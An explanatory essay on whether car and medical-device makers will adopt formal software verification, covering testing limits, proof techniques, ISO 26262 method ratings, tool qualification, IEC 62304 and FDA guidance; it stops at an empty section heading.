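# Will car and medical-device makers adopt formal verification of software as oversight increases?

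## Software proof and the rules for cars and medical devices

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to show that software meets a stated property for every input it may receive. It is one of the formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and checking software. Researchers have worked on these techniques since the 1960s, and the standards for aircraft and railway software accept proofs as evidence of safety. The software in brakes, steering, infusion pumps and pacemakers can also kill people when it fails, but car and medical-device makers rely mainly on testing and on review by other engineers.

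Whether tighter oversight will change this depends on what a proof can establish that a test cannot, and on who, if anyone, is in a position to ask for one.

### Testing and three alternatives

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A failed test proves that there is a fault, but a passed test covers only the inputs the tester chose, so testing can never show that a program has no faulty runs, as ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues point out in *Formal Methods in Industry*. Engineers often judge a set of tests by its structural coverage, the share of code statements, decisions or conditions that the tests exercise. Even full coverage can leave almost every input value untried.

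Abstract interpretation analyses code without running it. The tool replaces exact values with a description that includes all of them, such as an interval, and carries that description through the program line by line. If no error falls within the description, none can occur in the real program. The drawback is that the method raises false alarms. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 30,000 and the program sets *y* to 30,000 − *x*, then *x* + *y* is always 30,000. A tool that tracks only intervals treats *x* and *y* as unrelated numbers between 0 and 30,000, so it warns that the sum might reach 60,000. The method works best on faults that would be errors in any program, such as division by zero or writing outside an array, and seldom settles whether the program computes the right thing.

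*Implementation Guidance for the Adoption of SPARK* (2018), by the programming-tool maker AdaCore and the French defence and aerospace group Thales, separates tools that analyse source code into bug finders, which detect some violations of a property, and verifiers, which guarantee that there are none. Vendors sell both as "static analysis", so a company that reports using static analysis is not necessarily doing formal verification.

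Model checking explores every reachable state of a model or program, within stated limits. An engineer might ask whether an infusion pump can ever deliver a drug while its door is open. The tool either confirms that no sequence of events leads to this or produces a counterexample, which is a step-by-step trace ending in the violation. The trace makes the fault easy to understand and repair. Large systems are hard to check because the number of states multiplies with each component. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combined states, and ter Beek and colleagues note that realistic models may not fit in memory. They also note that many model checkers do not handle floating-point variables. When the model describes a design, the result applies to the product only as far as the code follows the design.

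In deductive verification, engineers give each piece of code a contract, made up of a precondition that states what the code may assume and a postcondition that states what must hold when it finishes. A tool turns the code and contract into logical formulas and tries to prove them. Because the proof of a function relies only on the contracts of the functions it calls, engineers can verify one function at a time, and the size of the variables' number ranges hardly matters. But they have to write the contracts, sometimes have to guide the prover, and may have to rewrite the code. For example, SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for this kind of proof, excluded pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) at the time of the 2018 guidance, though later versions allow a restricted form of them.

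### An averaging function

A few lines of code are enough to show the difference. Suppose that a control unit averages two sensor readings, each a signed 16-bit integer and so between −32,768 and 32,767. In the programming language C, the obvious function is this:

```c
int16_t average(int16_t a, int16_t b) {
    return (a + b) / 2;
}
```

The function returns 15 for readings of 10 and 20, 0 for −40 and 40, and 2,000 for 1,000 and 3,000. It has a single statement, so the first test alone achieves full statement coverage. But on a 16-bit processor, C normally computes the sum in 16 bits, and two readings of 20,000 add up to 40,000, which exceeds the signed 16-bit maximum of 32,767. The C standard leaves the result of this overflow undefined. A typical processor wraps the sum to −25,536, so the function returns −12,768 instead of 20,000.

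Two readings can form about 4.29 billion pairs (65,536 × 65,536), and exactly a quarter of them overflow. A tester who drew pairs at random from the whole range would find the fault almost at once, but one who picked plausible readings from normal operation might never find it. At a million tests a second, trying every pair would take about 72 minutes, but trying every combination for a function of four such readings would take more than half a million years. Even trying every pair would miss the fault on a desktop computer, where C normally adds these numbers in 32 bits, so the sum fits and every test passes on code that fails in the product.

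Errors of this kind are easy to make in other languages. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives the same short factorial program in OCaml and Haskell. For the factorial of 30, the Haskell version prints the correct 33-digit number, while the OCaml version prints a wrong 18-digit number without warning.

A prover does not try the pairs one by one. For the addition to be safe, the following condition must hold, with *a* + *b* standing for the true mathematical sum:

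> For all *a* and *b* from −32,768 to 32,767: −32,768 ≤ *a* + *b* ≤ 32,767.

The tool looks for values that satisfy the first part and violate the second. If it can show that there are none, the condition is proved. Here such values exist, and a tool that reports counterexamples might return *a* = 20,000 and *b* = 20,000. The programmer can repair the function by doing the addition in 32 bits:

```c
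int16_t average(int16_t a, int16_t b) {
    return (int16_t)(((int32_t)a + (int32_t)b) / 2);
}
```

The sum now lies between −65,536 and 65,534, which fits easily in 32 bits, and half of it lies between −32,768 and 32,767, which fits the 16-bit result. Simple arithmetic establishes both ranges for every pair of inputs at once.

So far the proof shows only that nothing overflows. A function that always returned zero would pass the same check. To exclude it, the engineer must add a postcondition, for example that the result equals the true sum divided by two and rounded towards zero. A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and a good specification is hard to write. Ter Beek and colleagues observe that many requirements in ordinary language are vague, incomplete or confusing.

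A proof also depends on its assumptions. Instead of changing the averaging code, the engineer could have added a precondition that both readings lie between 0 and 16,383. The largest possible sum is then 32,766, so the original function can be proved free of overflow. If a colleague later fits a sensor that reports values up to 30,000, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't rule out an overflow in use unless someone also checks that the callers meet the precondition. Real projects depend on many such assumptions. NVIDIA's *Prerequisites and Assumptions*, part of the chip company's published process for automotive software, assumes that code in other languages meets the contracts of the SPARK code it calls or is called by, and that the software's architecture prevents simultaneous calls from interfering with each other's data. Engineers have to establish these things by review, testing or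 some other means, and hardly any advocates of proof propose to abandon testing altogether.

### Who checks the maker

In the United States, nobody approves a new car model before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety agency, issues safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the law requires "reasonable care" in making this certification. The standards must be objective, and they set what NHTSA calls "a threshold of performance" for the vehicle or part. Such a standard can specify how a car must brake but let the manufacturer choose how to verify the braking software.

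Pressure on American car software therefore comes mostly after the sale. A manufacturer must notify owners of a safety-related defect and remedy it, even where no federal standard covers the part, and NHTSA can investigate and impose civil penalties. NHTSA also orders companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists seven recalls prompted by the agency's follow-up with companies under that order between June 2025 and July 2026. The threat of a recall gives a company a reason to prevent faults, but it gives a reason to choose proof over more testing only if proof prevents them more cheaply.

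Europe uses type approval. Under the vehicle regulation of the European Union (2024), an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the legal requirements. Technical services do much of the work. UNECE, the United Nations commission where many vehicle rules originate, defines them as bodies that an authority designates to carry out tests or inspections on its behalf. VDA, the German car makers' association, notes that member states must now also spot-check vehicles already on the market.

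The authority looks further into the development process for fully automated vehicles. European Union rules require the maker to explain the software's architecture, identify the design methods and tools, and open its safety analysis to inspection. The authority also audits the company's safety management system, meaning its processes for managing risk over the product's life. The rules list hardware-in-the-loop testing (a real control unit connected to a simulated car), road testing and tests with real users as evidence for validation, and they allow any other appropriate testing. A maker could presumably include a proof in its file, but it would gain no obvious advantage, since the track tests and spot checks would go ahead anyway.

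Outside reviewers examine many medical devices before they go on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts most low-risk devices from premarket review. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market; for the riskiest, it must supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. FDA reviewers read documentation about the software and can ask for more. In the European Union, this task falls to notified bodies, which are independent organisations that national authorities designate and manufacturers pay. They examine the maker's quality system and technical documentation for all but the lowest-risk devices. The manufacturer then declares conformity and applies the CE mark. An FDA reviewer or a notified body could therefore question a maker's argument about its software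 before sale, which no American official does for an ordinary car.

Car companies and their suppliers fill part of that gap privately by hiring assessors, such as the German TÜV companies, to judge their work against ISO 26262. This international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D. The assessor can't ban a car, but its view of proof affects what proof costs. If it grants certification credit, meaning it accepts a proof in place of a test or other required evidence, the company can save the work of producing that evidence; otherwise the company pays for both.

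### Laws, standards and the direction of oversight

ISO 26262 is not a law. While the final draft of its first edition was out for ballot, the US National Academies called it a "voluntary standard" intended to guide manufacturers and their suppliers. In the United States, a car maker certifies against the federal safety standards, not ISO 26262, so Ter Beek and colleagues' statement that regulators typically require compliance is too strong there. They also write that customers expect compliance, which is more plausible. A car maker can write the standard into a supplier's contract, and after an accident a court may ask whether the company followed accepted practice.

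Medical software has a similar arrangement. The main standard, IEC 62304, sorts software into safety classes by the harm a failure could cause. The FDA recognises the standard, so manufacturers can cite conformity with it in a submission, but they are not legally required to use it. A regulator can supervise the use of a standard more closely without changing what the standard recommends, so if the standard accepts testing, more inspectors will lead manufacturers to document their tests better.

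Oversight is not increasing everywhere. In January 2025 NHTSA (2025) proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles. Applicants would have needed independent assessments of their conformance to industry standards and of their safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The car makers' association Auto Innovators (2025) asked how outside assessment could fit with self-certification. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that earlier that month the agency published 14 final rules removing text it considered obsolete from its vehicle regulations.

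Yet two days before the withdrawal, the United States had voted with China, Japan and Europe for a global UN regulation on automated driving. The draft on which NHTSA had sought comments required a safety case and a safety management system. The vote does not by itself change American law. In March 2026 NHTSA had also begun work on its own performance requirements for automated driving, which, like every federal vehicle standard, will have to be objective and come with objective test procedures. A safety case leaves more room for proof than a performance standard does, because the manufacturer chooses the evidence and has to defend it, rather than only having to show that the vehicle passes set tests.

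### Four degrees of adoption

"Adopting formal verification" can mean anything from buying an analysis tool to reorganising how a company writes software, so forecasters have to specify which they mean. The table lists four degrees of adoption and the evidence that would show a company has reached each.

| Degree | What the company does | Evidence of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ruling out run-time errors | Applies abstract interpretation or proof to show that production code cannot, for example, overflow or divide by zero | Routine use of a verifier, with every remaining alarm resolved or justified |
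| 2. Model checking of designs | Checks the logic of a controller or protocol before or alongside coding | Models kept up to date as the product changes |
| 3. Proof of selected units with certification credit | Proves chosen pieces of code against contracts and omits some tests as a result | An assessor's or regulator's acceptance of the proof in place of other evidence |
| 4. Proof as the normal method | Proves the most critical software by default and justifies exceptions | Company rules and product records covering whole classes of software |

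A company need not move through the degrees in order. It may model-check a communication protocol for years without ever running a verifier on its code. The degrees also differ from the technical levels in AdaCore and Thales' guidance, which describe how much a proof covers. At Stone, the code respects the SPARK rules. Bronze adds correct data flow, Silver adds freedom from run-time errors, Gold adds proof of key safety or security properties, and Platinum is full proof of the requirements. The guidance recommends Silver as the default target for critical software and Gold only for a subset of it, and advises against Platinum during initial adoption. A team could reach Gold on one component and still repeat every unit test because its assessor insisted. That would be a technically advanced use of proof but would fall short of the third degree.

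NVIDIA describes SPARK as a way to verify properties formally "in place of dynamic testing", which is the aim of the third degree. In NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, requirements and code are both written in SPARK, and a tool proves that they agree. Such a published process shows that a company has worked out how to replace dynamic testing with proof. It does not by itself show how many products use the process or that an assessor has accepted the result.

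Oversight affects the four degrees unequally. A company can start with the first or second on its own, whatever the regulator thinks, because an analysis tool or a model can pay for itself by finding faults early. The third requires the consent of someone outside the company. For the fourth, a company would have to trust that consent to hold across many products and years, and have enough engineers who can write the contracts.

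## What ISO 26262 says about formal methods

ISO 26262 does not require formal proof for any car software, however dangerous a failure would be. At its two highest grades, it recommends formal verification but highly recommends inspection and several kinds of test. A company can choose fairly freely among these methods, provided it can defend its choice to an assessor.

### How a hazard gets its grade

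Engineers assign the grade before anyone writes code. They combine each possible malfunction with a driving situation and rate the resulting event for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for fatal injuries or ones the victim may not survive. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in that situation, regardless of how likely the fault is. Controllability runs from C1, where people can easily avoid the harm, to C3, where avoiding it is very difficult or impossible.

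The standard uses a table to turn these ratings into an ASIL. Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook from a maker of modelling software, reproduces the table, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Any lower total gives QM (quality management), which means that the company's ordinary quality processes are enough.

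If an electric steering motor turned the wheels without a command on a motorway, the event might rate S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. At parking speed, the same fault might rate S1, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL A. Of the 36 combinations in the table, only one leads to ASIL D and half lead to QM. Engineers may not lower a rating by counting safety mechanisms they plan to build into the system.

Each hazardous event leads to a safety goal, whose ASIL passes down through successive layers of requirements to the software units. A component that serves several requirements takes the highest ASIL among them. A company can lower the ASIL by decomposition, which the tool vendor LDRA's *ISO 26262, functional safety, and ASILs* describes as giving redundant safety requirements to sufficiently independent parts of the design. Decomposition is therefore an alternative to formal proof, because a company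 that adds an independent second channel can verify each channel less rigorously.

### The ratings for each method

Part 6 of the standard covers software. One of its tables lists 14 methods for verifying a software unit and rates each at every ASIL. Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means no recommendation for or against.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
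| Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o |
| Pair programming | + | + | + | + |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Control-flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Data-flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static analysis based on abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + |
| Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
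| Interface test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ |
| Resource usage evaluation | + | + | + | ++ |
| Back-to-back test of model and code, if applicable | + | + | ++ | ++ |

The ratings come from a 2024 white paper by the tool vendor Black Duck, which prints all four columns of the table. The paper wrongly dates the table to 2012 and garbles the name of the abstract-interpretation row, but all 14 of its ASIL D ratings match those Ansys takes from the 2018 edition.

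Semi-formal verification rates higher than formal verification at every grade, although it gives weaker evidence. It starts from a description such as a state diagram, from which engineers might generate tests to run on the code. The ratings probably reflect what car companies could already do when the committee wrote them. Similarly, the standard recommends formal notations for design but does not highly recommend them. NVIDIA notes this in explaining why its own process also permits other notations.

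The 2018 edition rearranged the standard's tables, so older accounts can mislead. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces the corresponding list from the 2011 edition, Table 9, which contained only reviews and analyses. Unit testing had its own clause. Since 2018, analyses and tests have shared one list, Table 7, and Table 9 has dealt with structural coverage. The change favors proof, at least on paper, because a proof and a test are now alternatives in the same table, whereas previously a company chose its analyses and then tested the unit anyway.

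Vendors interpret the rows broadly. Black Duck lists its static analyser, Coverity, as support for both semi-formal and formal verification. But Coverity's safety manual covers the risk of false negatives (faults the tool misses), so it is a bug finder rather than a verifier. AbsInt, which sells analysers based on abstract interpretation, has a better case for counting sound static analysis as a formal method, because a sound analysis misses no violation of the property it checks.

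### Choosing methods and justifying a substitute

Companies' freedom to choose methods comes from instructions near the front of Part 6, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018). In tables with entries numbered 1, 2, 3, every recommended or highly recommended method applies, although a company may substitute an unlisted method if it explains why the substitute meets the underlying requirement. Entries labelled 1a, 1b, 1c are alternatives, and the company must apply "an appropriate combination of methods", whether or not they appear in the table, and give a rationale for the selection. It should prefer the methods with the higher rating.

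All 14 entries for unit verification are alternatives. ISO's text permits a company to use even a single method if it can show that its choice produces the required evidence. Ansys explains such entries as a simple "or", from which the company picks one, but this leaves out that condition.

According to the same page, a rationale based on the listed methods is sufficient, so a company that uses everything rated "highly recommended" has little to explain. But a company that replaces a highly recommended test with a proof that is only recommended has to show why the proof is at least as good. Aviation has a separate supplement on when a proof may replace a test, whereas ISO 26262 leaves the argument to the company. A supplier may have to make that argument twice because, according to LDRA, car makers usually enforce conformance throughout their supply chains.

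Companies already win some arguments of this kind. Ansys sells a code generator that turns a model into C, and its handbook tells customers that they need not run back-to-back tests between the model and the generated code, because the generator is qualified and the code can be trusted to match the model. ISO 26262 rates these tests "highly recommended" at ASIL D. The handbook is sales material, but it includes certificates for the tools from the assessor TÜV SÜD. An assessor who accepts trust in a code generator in place of testing has less reason to object to the same kind of argument for a prover.

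### One ASIL D unit, with and without proof

In this example, a software unit in a steering system averages the readings from two torque sensors, limits the command to the motor and switches to a fallback if the sensors disagree. Its requirements are rated ASIL D. Part 6 calls for six kinds of evidence about such a unit, which the company could supply in either of the following ways.

| Evidence | Without proof | With proof |
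|---|---|---|
| The unit meets its requirements | Inspection; tests based on the requirements, including boundary values | Proof that the command stays within its limit; tests for requirements without contracts |
| The code matches the design | Inspection and semi-formal verification | Proof against contracts in the design; inspection of the contracts |
| The unit fits the hardware interface | Interface tests | Contracts that state the sensor ranges; interface tests to confirm them |
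| Nothing unintended happens | Control-flow, data-flow and static code analysis; structural coverage | Proof of which variables the code reads and writes; inspection; coverage of unproved code |
| Time and memory suffice | Resource usage evaluation | The same |
| Safety measures work | Fault injection tests | Proof that the fallback takes over when readings disagree; fault injection for hardware faults |

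The set of methods without proof includes every method that the standard highly recommends at ASIL D except back-to-back testing, which applies only if there is a model. It leaves out formal verification and abstract interpretation. If the company does the work properly, nothing in Part 6 gives the assessor grounds to demand a proof as well.

A company that uses proof can skip many of the unit tests and some of the coverage analysis, but its engineers have to write the contracts and check that they express the requirements correctly. Coverage analysis takes substantial work at ASIL D, where the standard highly recommends branch coverage and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The company also needs a rationale for leaving proved code out of the coverage figures, because the standard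 deals with coverage separately from the choice of methods. NVIDIA argues that a full proof already achieves the purpose of coverage.

An ordinary proof of source code assumes that the processor executes instructions correctly, so it cannot replace a test in which engineers corrupt a memory cell to see whether the system detects the error. It also doesn't normally establish how long the code takes to run. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes specialised tools that analyse the compiled program, using abstract interpretation to calculate upper bounds on its running time and stack memory. A company could adopt one of these tools without proving any contracts.

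Closer scrutiny of rationales could even count against the set with proof, because assessors would have more questions about the less familiar method.

### Whether the prover can be trusted

A company that relies on a prover must also consider what happens if the tool is wrong. According to Ansys, Part 8 of the standard has the company first rate the tool's impact as TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error into the software or fail to detect one, and as TI1 otherwise. The company then rates its confidence that it would prevent or notice such a malfunction as TD1 (high), TD2 (medium) or TD3 (anything less). Together, the two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL), which, despite its name, expresses how much confidence the tool needs. TI1 always leads to TCL1, which requires no qualification. With TI2, the TCL number matches the TD number, so TD3 leads to TCL3, the most demanding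 level.

A prover doesn't change the code, so it cannot introduce an error, but it could miss one by reporting a false property as proved. That makes it TI2 wherever the company relies on its results. A false alarm only wastes the engineers' time.

The detection rating depends on what else the company does, so the same tool can have different confidence levels in two projects. If the company still runs all the unit tests, they might expose a mistaken proof, and it can argue for a better rating. If it drops the tests to save work, there may be nothing left to catch the mistake, which points to TD3 and hence TCL3, the level that requires the most qualification.

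A TCL3 tool can be qualified in four ways. At ASIL A and B, the standard highly recommends relying on experience with the tool or evaluating how its maker developed it. At ASIL C and D, it instead highly recommends validating the tool, typically with a suite of tests, or developing it under a safety standard. A long record of successful use therefore counts for less at ASIL C and D, where proof would matter most.

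A prover is harder to validate than its short output suggests. Some solvers can output a proof for a small independent program to check, which reduces the need to trust the solver. But the checker won't catch mistakes the tool made in translating the code and contracts into formulas, because it checks only the proof.

Most car companies would buy this assurance from the tool's maker. NVIDIA, for example, relies on AdaCore to qualify the Ada tools that need qualification for ASIL D. Even then, Black Duck notes that teams validating a tool for ASIL D must do so in their own build environment, to make sure that a faulty installation does not hide defects. It sells a kit for this validation.

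Free research tools start at a disadvantage in meeting safety standards. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, survey an open-source model checker that has won 43 awards in international verification and testing competitions, but list compliance with safety standards among its open challenges. Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, say that qualifying tools is one of the largest costs of certification. Their cost model has no measured values, however, so it doesn't show whether qualifying a prover would cost more than the tests it replaces.

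### The third edition

The 2018 edition is still in force. ISO confirmed it in 2024 and now marks it for revision. Work on a new Part 6 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), a post by the consultancy Omnex, reports that Part 6 has attracted about 300 comments, more than any other part.

Omnex expected the formal draft for voting in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. At least some parts have moved faster. On October 14, 2026, ISO opened 12-week ballots on the drafts of Part 8, which contains the rules on confidence in tools, and Part 10, the guidelines. Publication could therefore come earlier than Omnex forecast, although the parts can move at different speeds.

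Neither of the published previews of the new edition mentions a change to the ratings for formal verification. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), by the safety-certification company UL, says the edition will adapt Part 6 to machine learning. Omnex lists gaps the committees should fill, such as the validation of learned components, the handover between car and driver, and monitoring while the car is running. The drafters could raise formal verification from "recommended" to "highly recommended" at ASIL D, but these priorities give little reason to expect it.

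Even that change would take years to affect cars on the road. Both the current edition and the ISO draft of Part 8 exempt systems already under development on the date of publication. The methods are also alternatives, so a company could still choose tests and defend that choice. A higher rating would mainly help engineers who already want to use proof, because they would no longer have to argue that it is preferable to a test.

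### Neural networks and the missing specification

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that can arise even when a system works as designed, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian against a low sun. Andreasyan and colleagues say ISO 21448 addresses functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, including uncertain perception and unidentified unsafe situations. Developers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the system in them, and search for more in simulation and on the road until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

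ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies specifically to AI components. The developer has to derive safety requirements for the learned model, show that the training and test data are suitable and sufficiently complete, verify the model, and assemble the evidence into a safety case. UL expects the third edition of ISO 26262 to align with this document. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 makes proof the normal way to show that a network recognises what it should.

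Many of the older methods fit neural networks badly too. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification for machine learning in cars, lists code inspection and structural coverage among the practices that would need special treatment. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers in loops, so a test with a single image may cover almost every line. Millions of learned numbers determine the behaviour that matters, and an inspector cannot read them as rules.

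Proof has a different problem, because a prover needs a postcondition to check the network against. A postcondition is easy to write for an averaging function, but nobody has a formula for determining from an image's pixels whether it shows a pedestrian. Developers train a network on examples because they cannot write such a formula.

Researchers can prove narrower properties. A common one is local robustness, which says that small changes to an image do not change the answer. If *f* is the network, *x* an image and *ε* the largest allowed change to a pixel, the property is:

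> For every image *x′* whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most *ε*: *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*).

This proof covers far more images than a test of *x* alone, but it doesn't show that the network's answer is right. If the network misses the pedestrian in *x*, the proof shows that it also misses the pedestrian in all the similar images. The proof also doesn't cover images that differ from *x* by more than *ε*, and moving the pedestrian half a metre can change many pixels completely.

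Some networks are better suited to proof, such as one that calculates a motor setting from a few physical measurements. Engineers may be able to state limits that the setting must never exceed. In perception, the ordinary code around the network is a more promising target. Andreasyan and colleagues describe systems that combine ASIL B perception with ASIL D braking and steering. The standard makes no recommendation about formal verification at ASIL B but recommends it at ASIL D. In the ASIL D part of the system, a conventional program can check the network's output before the car acts on it. Engineers could prove that this program always commands braking when the measured distance falls below a calculated limit. The guarantee would still depend on the sensor measuring the distance correctly.

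## What medical software standards say about formal methods

IEC 62304, the main standard for medical device software, specifies the activities a manufacturer must carry out but mostly leaves the choice of technique to the manufacturer. It has no table that ranks verification methods. FDA guidance takes much the same approach. Device makers can therefore formally verify their code, but they have no written rule on when a proof can replace a test.

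### Safety classes in IEC 62304

The 2006 edition puts software in Class A if it cannot cause injury, Class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and Class C if it could cause death or serious injury. It also lets a hardware safeguard lower the class by one step, from C to B or from B to A. A 2015 amendment extended this to other safeguards outside the software and allowed a direct drop to Class A. Even software that controls a dangerous function can now fall into Class A if an independent hardware cut-off makes the remaining risk acceptable. A manufacturer can therefore reduce its verification work by adding hardware, much as a car maker can by decomposition.

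The table shows how the required work increases with the software's safety class. It follows the summary of the 2006 requirements in LDRA's *Verification of Medical Device Software in Compliance with IEC 62304 1:2006*, but also includes system testing for Class A, a requirement the amendment added.

| Activity | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Yes | Yes | Yes, including standards, methods and tools |
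| Software requirements | Yes | Yes, including risk controls | Yes, including risk controls |
| Architecture | No | Yes | Yes, including separation of critical items |
| Detailed design | No | Division into units | Verified design of every unit and interface |
| Unit verification | No | Yes | Yes, against additional criteria |
| Integration testing | No | Yes | Yes |
| System testing | Since 2015 | Yes | Yes |

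A manufacturer can also divide a Class C system into items with different classes if the less critical items cannot interfere with the more critical ones. In an infusion pump, the dosing code might be Class C and the code that displays past treatments Class A. This can reduce the code worth proving to a few units. A proof could also support the division, for example by showing that the display code never writes to memory outside its own area.

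Medical software standards have no counterpart to the list of 14 methods in ISO 26262. *How to assure correctness and safety of medical software*, by Arcaini, Bonfanti and colleagues, observes that IEC 62304 and the FDA's main guidance on validation describe common engineering activities without indicating which methods would assure safety. An annex to IEC 62304 does refer readers for good techniques to IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, whose tables include formal proof. But the annex contains no requirements, so manufacturers can ignore the reference.

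### A temperature alarm as a Class C unit

Arcaini and colleagues built a formal model of a haemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood outside the body. One rule in the model flags an error and raises an alarm when the dialysing fluid is hotter than 41 °C. The operator can silence the alarm, but the error remains until the temperature returns to an acceptable level. Overheated fluid can destroy blood cells, so in a real machine the code for this rule would probably be Class C unless separate hardware gave enough protection.

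For such a unit, the manufacturer must write a detailed design, check it against the architecture and choose a strategy for verifying the code. The code must also meet acceptance criteria, which according to LDRA cover areas such as the order of events, data and control flow, fault handling, initialisation of variables, memory overflows and boundary values.

A proof could supply much of this evidence. The engineers might write a postcondition requiring the error flag to be on after any reading above 41 °C, and a prover would check it for every reading and every earlier state of the unit. Tests at 40.9, 41.0 and 41.1 °C would check the boundary, but only in the states the tester thought of. Data-flow analysis can establish that the code never reads a variable before giving it a value, and abstract interpretation can rule out memory overflows.

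The engineers would have to choose the postcondition carefully. The proof would fail if they chose the seemingly natural requirement that the alarm sounds whenever the fluid is above 41 °C, because the operator may have silenced the alarm while the fluid was still hot. Someone would then have to decide whether the code or the requirement was wrong.

IEC 62304 leaves room for manufacturers to verify individual software units by proof instead of testing. They must establish methods for verifying each unit and, "where verification is done by testing", as LDRA puts it, must also evaluate the test procedures. That condition would be unnecessary if testing were the only acceptable method. Proof cannot replace the later integration and system tests, which the standard specifically requires. ANSI's *Medical device software*, a catalogue entry for IEC 62304, adds that the standard does not cover validation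 or final release of the device.

Vendors already sell formal analysis to device makers. MathWorks' *Best Practices for IEC 62304 Compliance with Model-Based Design* (2022) recommends one of the company's tools for detecting run-time errors in Class C code. Another analyses a design model and either generates the test cases needed for full coverage or shows that no test could reach the uncovered part. The second tool mostly produces more tests, so the manufacturer can present the results in the form reviewers are used to.

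### What the FDA expects to see

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) never mentions formal methods or proof. It uses the word "formal" mostly to describe design reviews, which are documented examinations that include people from outside the development team. The agency recommends no specific technique and allows any alternative approach that satisfies the law.

Much of the FDA's reasoning could support an argument for formal proof. The agency warns that developers cannot test most software exhaustively, that a program can pass tests of all its code and functions and still be wrong, and that testing alone is usually not enough. But it also considers testing necessary, and recommends combining it with other techniques, such as inspections and static analysis. It expects testing tools to be at least as good as the product they help to develop, and expects documented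 evidence that they work for their intended use. A prover that replaced tests would presumably have to meet the same standard.

According to the guidance, the FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those cases, the defect came from a change made after the software's first release. Proof could help catch such defects, because once a unit has contracts, a tool can recheck the changed code against them with little extra work. It would not help if the change altered what the software was supposed to do and nobody updated the contracts.

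The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) covers the documents a manufacturer should submit before sale. It does not name formal methods either, and the agency explicitly avoids recommending how to verify software. A device needs Enhanced documentation if a software flaw could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. Other devices need Basic documentation. In the FDA's examples, a pacemaker needs Enhanced documentation and a blood pressure monitor with an inflatable cuff needs Basic. Manufacturers must assess the risk as if the device had no risk controls, so the hardware cut-off that moved software into Class A under IEC 62304 would not reduce the documentation the FDA expects.

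At the Basic level, the FDA asks for a summary of unit and integration testing and a full report on system testing. At the Enhanced level, it also asks for all unit and integration test protocols and reports, including expected results, observed results and pass/fail decisions. A proof doesn't fit this format because it covers all inputs at once and has no observed results to list. The manufacturer may submit different documentation that satisfies the legal requirements, and can ask the FDA for feedback beforehand through a Pre-Submission.

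The FDA accepts a declaration of conformity with IEC 62304 in place of documents about development planning, maintenance and configuration management, but not in place of test reports. A company could thus comply with IEC 62304 by proving a unit correct instead of testing it, and still have to explain to the FDA why a test report was missing.

The FDA's quality system regulation covers how manufacturers develop devices, whether or not the devices need premarket review. Since February 2, 2026, it has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management of medical devices. Clause 7.3 of that standard requires manufacturers to plan verification and document their methods and acceptance criteria. The clause does not mention formal methods, but a manufacturer could list proof among its methods. The FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones, so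 the change gives manufacturers no new reason to choose proof.

Security is a better reason to use formal verification. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued the day after the quality rule took effect, points out that a fault may seem acceptable because it appears only sporadically in clinical use, but an attacker could seek it out and trigger it continuously. Tests based on normal use are unlikely to find such a fault. A verifier that rules out writing beyond the end of an array does so for every input, including those an attacker would choose.

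The FDA allows alternative approaches, but it asks manufacturers to show that they have implemented and tested their security controls. Since March 2023, US law has also required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit cybersecurity information before sale. The law does not prescribe a verification method, but it gives makers more reason to find memory errors. This could lead more companies to adopt the first degree of formal verification, ruling out run-time errors.

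### The second edition of IEC 62304

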